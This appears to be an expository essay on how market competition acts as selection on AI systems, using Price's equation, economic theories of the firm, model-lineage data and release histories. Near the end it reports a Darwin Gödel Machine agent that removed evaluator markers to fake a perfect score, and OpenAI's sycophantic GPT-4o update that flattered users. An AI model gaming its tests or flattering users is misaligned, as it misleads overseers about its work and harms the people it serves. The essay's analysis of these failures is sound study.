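# How market competition selects which AI systems are built and deployed

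## Selection in biology and in markets

People and companies copy, fund and run the AI systems that make money, and drop the ones that do not. Over the years this changes what kinds of system exist, somewhat as breeding changes cattle. Some economists and AI researchers treat the process as selection in the biological sense and ask which traits it favours.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, compared the development of machines to biological evolution in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. His letter to The Press of Christchurch, *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius", described a "mechanical kingdom" that had grown up beside the animal and vegetable ones. It had developed from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Butler suggested that the watch had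 descended from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants.

Butler did not explain why people would keep preferring better machines until his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In his account, machines cannot struggle with one another, so people do it for them. Anyone who fails to encourage good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind those who do, and the better machines multiply as a result. This can happen without anyone wanting machines to advance, as long as people want to keep up with their neighbours.

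Butler was less sure who would control the breeding. He wrote in the letter that producing new machines would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since "man's interest lies in that direction". Modern writers call selection domestication when people choose the criteria and control reproduction, and they call AI feral when it reproduces without human control over which variants survive. Butler used "domestication" in the opposite sense, expecting people to become the machines' domestic animals, kindly treated and probably better off. His remedy, surely not entirely serious, was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if people found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had begun.

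### Lewontin's conditions

Butler offered an analogy, and an analogy cannot settle whether machines evolve by selection or only look as if they did. For that one needs a definition of selection that does not mention genes. Biologists often take theirs from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose summary Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stated three principles:

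1. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations, so that fitness is heritable.

While these hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will undergo evolutionary change.

He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would serve as well as Mendel's. He also did not make scarcity a condition for selection. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, a product can lose market share while every product's sales are rising, even though the word "competition" suggests a fight over a fixed number of customers.

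Lewontin also described an experiment in which a variant's advantage depended on its environment. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA into a test tube with its raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. The chemical is a selection pressure, which means anything in the environment that makes some variants spread faster than others.

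In AI, a system's fitness is the rate at which people copy, fund and run it or its design, regardless of its value to people. For example, a fraud tool that spreads quickly has high fitness. A lineage is a series of AI systems in which later ones inherit something from earlier ones.

By 1985 Lewontin was calling his three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" (*Evolution and Natural Selection*). Godfrey-Smith thought such summaries have two different roles, and proposed two new formulations. One problem with "sufficient" is easiest to see in the algebra.

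### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that several products share a market, and that product *i* has a share *x<sub>i</sub>* of total sales. Each quarter its sales grow by a factor *w<sub>i</sub>*. Its share in the next quarter is then

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,w_i}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_j x_j\,w_j$$

where the bar marks an average over the whole market, weighted by sales. This is the replicator equation in its discrete form. A product gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. Take three products with constant growth factors:

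| Product | Growth factor per quarter | Share at start | Share after 4 quarters | Share after 8 quarters | Sales after 8 quarters (total at start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 50 |
| B | 1.1 | 30% | 29% | 23% | 64 |
| C | 1.3 | 20% | 38% | 59% | 163 |

Product A's sales never fall, but its share drops from half the market to less than a fifth. Product B's sales more than double in two years, but its share also shrinks, because its growth factor of 1.1 beats the market average (1.09) only in the first quarter. After that, C's growing share pushes the average above 1.1. The products themselves stay the same throughout, so the rise in the average growth factor to 1.20 by the end comes entirely from the change in their market shares.

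Real growth factors do not sit still for two years, of course. Rivals cut prices, and a product may grow faster simply because many people already use it. A deeper limitation is that makers revise their products, and the replicator equation has no place for revision. The equation that George Price published in 1970 does have one. Let *z* be any trait that one can put a number on, and let Δ*z* be the amount by which it changes between one version of a product and the next. Then the average of the trait across the market changes by

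$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term is selection among variants. It contains the covariance of growth and the trait, which is positive when products with more of the trait grow faster. The second term is the average change made to the trait during copying, weighted toward faster-growing products.

Suppose that the trait is the percentage of tasks a product finishes without stopping to ask its user, and that it is 20 for A, 40 for B and 60 for C. The sales-weighted average is 34. Over one quarter, the shift in market shares alone raises the average by about 1.6 points, to 35.6 (the covariance, 1.74, divided by 1.09). Now suppose that all three makers, worried about mistakes, also release new versions that ask more often, which lowers each figure by 2 points. The second term is then −2, and the average ends the quarter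 at 33.6, lower than it started even though buyers moved towards the more independent products.

If the makers' revisions had lowered the average by as much as selection raised it, the average would not have changed. The three products would still have differed, grown at different rates and closely resembled their predecessors. So the three conditions guarantee a change in the average only if revision does not undo it.

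Price's equation is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so by itself it predicts nothing. It also does not show why growth and a trait go together. Customers may want the trait, or they may want something else that comes with it, in which case it is a correlated trait, one that changes because it is tied to another trait under selection. For example, a buyer who pays for a faster system may also get a more independent one. The two terms are still useful for locating disagreements. Someone who thinks developers can steer AI by building it differently is relying on the second term. Someone who thinks the market will decide regardless expects the first term to outweigh the second, or expects competition to eventually determine how developers revise their systems too.

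### Firms as the things selected

Economists applied selection to firms long before anyone applied it to AI. Textbooks of the 1940s assumed that firms maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that when the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, so "maximise profit" doesn't tell a firm what to do. He proposed dropping the assumption but keeping most of its predictions, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever they were trying to do. He compared this to thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving later, even though none of them planned anything. If the petrol were on a different road, the pattern of traffic would change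 even if every driver chose the same road as before.

In another of his examples, this one closer to business, wages rise and every businessman says on a questionnaire that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital still gain a cost advantage, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm comes to use less labour, even though no firm has changed its methods.

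Alchian then added purposeful behavior to his account. Firms copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, and because they copy imperfectly, some innovate by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Alchian cautioned that a firm's survival proves little. A surviving firm has only beaten its actual competitors, which may all have performed well below their best. Trial and error can also leave a firm stuck short of the best outcome, as a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound. And long survival may be luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred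 pairs would still be playing. An observer who saw only those pairs might well attribute their endurance to something other than chance.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which lie roughly as if each had worked out where it would catch the most sunlight, because leaves grow better where there is sun. Similarly, he argued, firms whose habits happen to coincide with maximising returns will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources and survive only if someone outside supplies more.

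Friedman's claim goes further beyond Alchian's than it seems to, because a firm can be better than its present rivals and still be far from the best possible. Alchian had warned that economists might be wrong to expect firms to converge on the optimum. Friedman made an exception for firms that receive resources from outside, and it deserves more weight than he gave it, because investors in a young industry may supply those resources for many years.

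Edith Penrose thought the whole comparison between biology and markets was a mistake. In *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Levallois reconstructs her 1952 attack on both Alchian and the economist Kenneth Boulding. Penrose accepted analogies that merely enliven a dull passage, but she argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common. People run firms on purpose, and in her view a theory of the firm that leaves out the search for profit as a human motive leaves out the main cause.

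Her other objection was about politics. To hand the growth of firms over to laws of nature, she wrote, draws attention away from human decisions, ethics and public policy, and gives the subject an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest" and compared it to a prize rose, which somebody can produce only by sacrificing the early buds around it. He saw in this a law of nature and of God. (The rose was an odd choice. A gardener does the cutting.)

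The objection about motives has lost much of its force. Lewontin's conditions can hold when people act with purpose. People can introduce variation deliberately and buy products for their own purposes, and deliberate redesign has its own term in Price's equation. Alchian had said explicitly that he was not denying purposive behaviour, and according to Levallois, Penrose later told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion. The mathematics does not answer her political objection, however. The growth factors in the table above are inputs that a tax, a liability rule or a large buyer's purchasing policy would change. Writing as though they were facts of nature decides a political question without arguing for it.

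Sidney Winter asked what imitators copy if successful firms don't know why they succeed, and why unfit firms should disappear if competition is weak. He and Richard Nelson proposed an answer to the first question in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, routines play the part of genes. A routine is a firm's settled way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring staff or choosing research projects. Routines persist because staff repeat them and teach them to newcomers. Firms with profitable routines expand, which spreads those routines, and firms in trouble search for new ones. This search departs from Darwin, as Nelson and Winter openly accepted, because variation arises when a firm needs it, and the firm then passes on what it has learned.

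Nelson never thought biology should determine the theory. In a 2007 exchange that Levallois quotes, Nelson urged economists to start from the processes they can observe, while Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen preferred to draw testable hypotheses from a general theory. Nelson's approach has some merit for AI because the algebra is general enough to fit almost anything, so most of the content has to come from what developers and buyers do.

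### How hard markets select

Data on productivity bear on Winter's question about weak competition. Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, whereas they would be about equally efficient if markets quickly removed poor performers. Chad Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reported that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow had found average gaps of more than five to one in China and India. Firms evidently have slack, meaning they can depart from what is most profitable without going out of business, and in some places they have a lot of it.

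Efficiency only partly determines whether a firm survives. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which mixes how well a plant produces with how much it can charge. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the two by studying American plants whose products hardly vary, such as concrete, white bread and block ice, and for which they had data on both physical quantities and prices. Plants that were physically more efficient tended to charge less. New plants charged less than established ones, so revenue figures understated how efficient the new plants were. Survival was more closely tied to profitability than to physical productivity. Efficiency helped plants stay open, but differences in demand mattered more, so a plant with loyal customers could outlast a more efficient one without them.

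Software differs from concrete, and an industry with a handful of large sellers may behave quite differently from one with thousands of small plants. But if survival depends on profitability even among makers of block ice, there is little reason to expect the technically best AI system to spread fastest. A product's earnings, and so its fitness, also depend on habit, reputation and the cost of switching to another supplier.

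### From firms to AI systems

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process of setting these weights. A developer, meaning a company or laboratory that trains AI models, runs the model on huge quantities of text while a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce prediction errors. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training, on selected examples or on people's ratings of the model's answers, and it accounts for much of the finished product's manner. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or placing orders, rather than only answering questions. Alignment means that an AI system behaves as the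 people it serves or affects intend.

Inheritance is far easier for AI models than for firms. A rival has to guess at another company's routines, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that copying lets developers spread a vast training cost over millions of running copies. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with the environment as a unit and so affect what gets copied (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). For AI, the weights, training data, methods and written instructions come close to being replicators. The product is the interactor, because customers judge the product and most of them know nothing about the weights.

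Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressure" broadly, for any force that shapes how systems evolve. They say the most salient such force today is gradient descent, but that developers and users replacing systems based on how well they perform in use could become more relevant in future. Replacement selects among variants that already exist, whereas gradient descent modifies a single set of weights, so in Price's terms gradient descent belongs with the changes made during copying. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which may be present even where nothing can adapt. For example, a company can face fierce rivals for years without changing its product.

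In these terms, the claim at issue is that capitalism acts as an evolutionary filter on AI, letting through only the systems that serve growth. "Growth" may mean an increase in output, capital or computing power, and one can increase without the others. For example, a system that wins customers from a rival makes its owner richer but may add nothing to output.

The claim that markets select AI systems can be a description or a prediction. As a description, it means that certain AI systems are in wide use today because copying them was profitable. One can check this against the record of what buyers and investors fund and abandon, and it may hold for some traits but not others. As a prediction, it means that market selection will continue, and will be strong enough that no developer or government can long preserve a trait it disfavours. Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour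 selfish AI is one such prediction, and Lo and Zhao have answered Butler's old forecast with an economic model. The prediction needs much more support than the description, because it requires that slack be small or shrinking and that developers' deliberate choices not outweigh the market's effect on the mix of systems.

The approving version holds that the outcome is good, or at least better than anything a planner would choose, and that people should therefore leave the filter alone. This doesn't follow from the descriptive or the predictive version. It also requires the premise that what is profitable is worth having, which can't be derived from a definition of fitness as a rate of copying. Rockefeller went from description to approval within a few sentences. One can also accept the prediction but deplore the result, as Butler at least pretended to, or admire the filter but doubt that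 it is strong enough to last.

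## How AI systems vary, get copied and are dropped

The worked example above gave each product a single growth factor, but with AI it is harder to say what the growth factor applies to. A company can lose customers while its rivals copy its methods, and a model can disappear from its maker's price list while thousands of modified copies stay in use. How fast AI systems turn over, and which traits become more common, therefore depends on whether one counts companies, methods, models or modified copies.

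### What to count

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, and people copy, modify or abandon the model as a whole, or train a successor from it. Dalla Riva treats gradient descent within a single training run as development, closer to the growth of one organism than to selection in a population, since it revises one set of weights and doesn't choose among competing models.

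The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change a trait. If a coding agent rarely asks permission before it deletes files, its developer can retrain it. But if customers keep switching from cautious agents to hasty ones, retraining changes only that developer's product, and other companies' hasty agents keep gaining market share.

Training and the market can also favour different things. The main phase of training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers and customers then keep or drop the finished model based on how it performs on benchmarks (standardised tests) and in use. A customer may care a great deal whether a proof is valid, but its validity may barely affect which word comes next, so Dalla Riva expects training on prediction alone to neglect some such distinctions. Fine-tuning trains the model for some of what customers want.

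Selection among variants can happen during development. In population-based training, a developer trains many candidates side by side and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. The developer chooses among them using its own tests, and customers see only the winner.

Dalla Riva also works out when model lineages would follow the standard equations of population genetics. Descendants must inherit from their parents with some mutation, the tasks that decide survival must stay roughly the same, and a lineage's success must depend on its own performance, regardless of its rivals. Under these conditions, the population's average error on those tasks tends to fall. In an experiment with tiny language models trained on translations of three books, selection lowered the error weakly but persistently. Dalla Riva thinks the assumptions are more plausible for such models than for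 commercial ones. The assumption about rivals seems the least plausible, because a commercial model's sales depend on what its competitors charge.

Methods, prompts and companies are possible units too. A method can spread among companies that share no weights, and an engineer can move a good prompt (the written instructions given to a model) from one model to another in seconds. Customers mostly buy products, so methods and prompts succeed or fail along with the products that contain them. A company can outlast all the models it has sold.

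### Variation and inheritance

Developers can vary a model's architecture (the layout of its network), training data, fine-tuning and prompt. A new architecture usually means training from scratch at great expense, whereas anyone can edit a prompt in a minute.

Cheap changes to AI models are far more common than expensive ones. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) examined models with recorded relationships to other models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In February 2026, these included about 61,000 base models, 244,000 fine-tuned models and 270,000 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained and attached to an existing model. They also included 125,000 quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware. Most models had few or no descendants, and a small minority accounted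 for a disproportionate share of the copying.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from the original, of which thirteen were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had direct derivatives of their own, and one had many more than the other.

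*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as one in which every model except the root has exactly one parent and starts from that parent's weights. But a merged model has several parents, because its maker averages their weights. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) includes such merges among the 143 relatives of a single Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

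Distillation fits a family tree even less well. It means training one model on the outputs of another. This doesn't require access to the other model's weights, so a rival can do it by paying for answers like any other customer. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A family tree based on weights would place these six under Qwen or Llama, though people presumably downloaded them for the way of reasoning they had acquired from R1.

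Laboratories also copy each other's published methods, such as fine-tuning on human ratings. Dalla Riva calls this horizontal transfer, a term biologists use for the passing of genes between unrelated bacteria. Unpublished know-how spreads when staff change employers. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot. A useful trait can therefore survive the company that invented it, and it is hard for one company to keep a trait, good or bad, to itself.

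*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of models on Hugging Face that disclose anything about their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Anyone can still copy an open model's weights, but they increasingly do so without knowing what gave the model its traits.

The changes people make when copying models tend to go in the same directions. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models resemble their siblings more than their parent. Random changes would usually produce the opposite result, because each sibling would depart from the parent in its own way. Fine-tuned models tended to support fewer languages than their parents, with a drift towards English. Derivatives also tended to have looser licences (at times against the parent's terms) and documentation about half as long. In Price's equation, these changes belong to the second term, which covers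 change during copying. They do not show that English-only models leave more descendants than multilingual ones. The data are also limited to the descriptions attached to models, which contain little information about the weights. Software fills in many of these descriptions automatically, so some of the resemblance between siblings may come from a shared template.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to V4

DeepSeek's main series of models shows several of these channels. The figures below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score.

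| Model | Released | Training compute (10<sup>24</sup> operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (March 2025 version) | 24 March 2025 | 3.3 | 137.1 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.8 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 4.2 | 144.9 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.6 |
| V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

According to DeepSeek's release notes, V3.1 began with the original V3 weights and continued their training on long documents. The compute figures appear to be cumulative. If so, this extra training used only about a tenth as much compute as V3 had. V3.2-Exp started from an update of V3.1 but changed the architecture so that the model can consult a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. The day it released V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. It kept the previous version on its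 paid service so that customers could compare the two, but only for about two more weeks.

V4-Pro used more than twice the compute of V3.2, which suggests that DeepSeek trained new weights from scratch, though compute alone doesn't prove it. If so, V4 descends from V3 through methods, data and staff rather than weights, and a family tree based on weights would show the two as unrelated. The score gain from V3 to V3.1 is also uncertain, because it is under two points and Epoch's margin of uncertainty for each model spans at least eight.

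### How systems are dropped

A price cut slows the sales of every rival and can make the seller's own older models pointless, but it doesn't remove any model by itself. Withdrawal is more abrupt. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, then its largest model, from its API because GPT-4.1 could do many of the same things at much lower cost. It had launched GPT-4.5 less than two months earlier. API customers have no copy of the weights, so they lose the model once its developer stops running it.

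Nobody can withdraw an open model in this way, and developers can keep building new models from it even as its use on a particular service falls. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Among each month's ten most used open models there, Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when no Meta model made the list. Yet Meta's Llama models still accounted for roughly a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face, even though Meta had released few new models over that year.

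A lineage can also end because its developer can't fund a successor. Developers have to pay for a new model before they can sell it, so a developer with neither profits nor investors has to stop, even if customers are still happy with the current model. Investors can also keep a loss-making lineage going, as in Friedman's exception. Developers cancel some products before anyone outside the company has used them. Few of these cancellations appear in public data, so a history of released models leaves out the selection made by developers alone.

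### How fast the leaders change

GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead the index from then through June 2026. Epoch puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the longest stay after GPT-4's. Epoch counted any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and says that several stays would be moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant increases.

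Turnover looks slower when counted by company, since OpenAI made five of the six models with the longest stays. Counted by country, there has been no turnover since 2023. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that every leading model in that period came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. The same list may support both the claim that no AI system keeps its lead for long and the claim that the same few firms always win.

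Leading an index is also different from being copied or used. In Lambert and Brand's data on about 1,500 open language models, roughly three quarters of all downloads went to models with fewer than ten billion weights, far smaller than the largest open models. Copying shifted heavily toward Qwen, whose share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

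Llama's decline was relative, like product B's in the earlier table. Its cumulative downloads grew by 47% between September 2025 and March 2026, from 324 million to 476 million. Qwen's started from almost the same figure and nearly tripled, to 942 million. Lambert and Brand think that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one available. Downloads are a rough measure of use, though, since automated tests download the same small models repeatedly, and a company that runs a model for millions of customers may have downloaded it only once.

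A country's share of downloads can vary greatly depending on which models a study counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covered 851,000 models of all kinds and put China's share of a recent year's downloads at 17.1%, slightly ahead of the United States. In Lambert and Brand's narrower and later data, Chinese models had 56% of all downloads to date.

### Three speeds of adaptation

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) asked how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn, and how much faster still when they can direct their own search for improvements. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. In each generation one action succeeds for everyone, the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise. Individuals who chose the successful action have offspring, and the others have none.

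A lineage in which a fraction *f* of individuals choose the first action grows fastest in the long run when *f* equals *p*. If all of them chose the likelier action, the lineage would do better in most generations and die out the first time the other action succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* is

$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Now the environment changes, so that *p* moves from an old value to a new one. A few individuals already behave in the way that suits the new value, and the rest still behave in the old way. Lo and Zhao compared three mechanisms by which the population could adapt:

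- **Darwinian:** behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only because the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
- **Lamarckian:** the badly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the new optimum, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed:** before learning, the badly adapted lineage generates *n* variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a fraction ρ. An evaluator keeps the best one.

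The lost growth then shrinks exponentially in the long run, at these rates per generation:

$$\kappa_D = 2\Delta, \qquad \kappa_L = -2\log(1-\lambda), \qquad \kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2G_n(\rho)$$

Here Δ is the growth initially lost by individuals who behave in the old way, and *G<sub>n</sub>*(ρ) is the average gain from the best of *n* variants. The third rate always exceeds the second, but the second exceeds the first only if λ > 1 − e<sup>−Δ</sup>, that is, if learning is effective enough to outpace selection.

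In the main example, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 is well adapted at the start, and learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, just above the required 7.8%. Lost growth falls to 1% of its initial value after about 145 generations under the Darwinian mechanism, 22 under the Lamarckian mechanism and 6.2 under the agent-directed mechanism with a single variant. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian mechanism takes 223 generations, which is slower than selection alone.

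Part of the agent-directed advantage comes from the assumptions. With ρ set at 0.5, a single variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, well over twice as much as learning does. Every variant also moves in the right direction, whereas real modifications often make a system worse. The Darwinian mechanism has no mutation, so it has to wait for a very rare type to spread. The ranking of the mechanisms is probably more robust than the size of the differences between them.

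More variants always help, but each one adds less than the last. Five variants bring the time down to 4.1 generations, and twenty bring it down to about 3.7. When variants cost money, an agent should therefore limit how many it uses, with a higher limit if variants are cheap or learning is slow.

The industry already combines the first two mechanisms. Customers moving from Llama to Qwen change the shares of existing lineages, and DeepSeek's continued training of V3 passed on what earlier versions had learned. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection weakens as learning makes the lineages more alike, because there is less difference for it to act on. Selection should weaken in much the same way among companies that copy each other quickly. Most of the change in AI would then come from developers revising their systems, and relatively little from shifts in market share, although the hope of gaining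 share may drive the revisions.

### AI systems that build their successors

Some examples of the agent-directed mechanism already exist. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful versions as parents for the next round. Developers report something similar on a larger scale, though with people in charge. Anthropic (2026) said in *When AI Builds Itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 the company added that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

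These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. AI's share of the code is also a poor guide to its share of the decisions, because a person can decide in one sentence what a thousand lines of code are for. Even so, if AI systems do more of the work of producing variants, a developer can try many more between releases. The developer then has less time to examine each variant and may leave that to AI systems as well.

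Faster search helps only if the test used to select variants rewards the right behaviour. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluators used to detect when an agent had only pretended to use a tool. Lo and Zhao analyse this kind of failure by giving the evaluator a wrong target. The agent's lineage then approaches the wrong behaviour exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and extra variants speed this up, while its measured performance keeps improving.

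Selection can still correct the population in their model, because the well-adapted lineage keeps growing faster. But the correction is slow when the error is small. If the right value is 0.60 and the evaluator aims at 0.55, it runs at about a sixteenth of the Darwinian speed in the main example. It also requires a surviving well-adapted lineage, which is less certain if competing developers distil from the same models and rely on the same AI systems to write and grade their code. "Well-adapted" in this model means growing fastest. Lo and Zhao interpret the right target as what developers intend, but in a market, selection would move the population towards whatever people pay to copy and run.

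## What customers, users and investors reward

Several groups decide which AI systems spread, and they want different things. Companies buy systems to get work done, most consumers use them free of charge, investors pay for models that don't exist yet, and governments buy for purposes of their own. The growth factor in the earlier equations is therefore an average over different kinds of buyer. If a share *s<sub>k</sub>* of a product's sales goes to buyers of kind *k*, and sales to them grow by a factor *w<sub>k</sub>*, the product as a whole grows by

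$$w = \sum_k s_k\,w_k$$

Suppose a product makes 80% of its sales to businesses and 20% to consumers. If business sales rise by 30% and consumer sales fall by 10%, total sales still grow by 22%, and whatever consumers disliked about the product becomes more common. Investors aren't part of this calculation because they don't buy the product.

### Business buyers

Some of the best public data on professional demand come from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked each model's daily use there from 11 January to 11 April 2025. Users took up improved models quickly, and demand for a new model settled within a few weeks. Some releases mostly drew use from existing models, while others mostly added to the total. Programming tools and role-playing characters make up a disproportionate share of OpenRouter's traffic. Switching models is also unusually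 easy there, and a bank that has spent months testing one supplier's model will presumably switch more slowly.

Price seems to have little effect on which models OpenRouter's customers use. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more use than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Claude cost $1.96 per million tokens and Gemini about 15 cents. Such a difference can be small compared with the value of a user's time. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour and a task takes a million tokens, saving her two minutes more than covers the extra $1.81.

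The 0.5–0.7% figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so the effect of quality hides much of the effect of price. The figure therefore can't be the response to a price cut. If it were, any seller could raise its price by 10%, lose less than 1% of its volume and take in about 9% more revenue, and DeepSeek would have lost revenue when it cut its prices by more than half. Price probably matters a great deal between close substitutes, such as two hosting companies that run the same open model.

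Anthropic's revenue suggests that business customers respond quickly to quality. It rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). In the third quarter it reached $16.8 billion, so growth slowed from 145% to 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and problems over data retention with another Anthropic model, Fable. He also mentions claims that demand dips in summer. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, but the data retention problem suggests that a business may reject a very capable model because of its terms.

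Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that these customers probably include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Such customers reward a model for being worth distilling, and their payments help fund the line of models they are copying.

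### GPT-4o and its users

People who use a chatbot for free still influence it through how much they use it and how they rate its answers. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to help train its models. By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT (Willison, 2025), so people who thought they were using one model had used several.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

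In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added users' ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The new version did well in standard tests, and the users who tried it in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version.

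In Price's terms, the flattery came in through revision, because OpenAI changed the model, not through customers moving to a more flattering rival. Users' tastes still shaped that revision, since OpenAI had changed the model towards what users rated highly. People rated single answers highly, but many of them objected when they saw the overall pattern.

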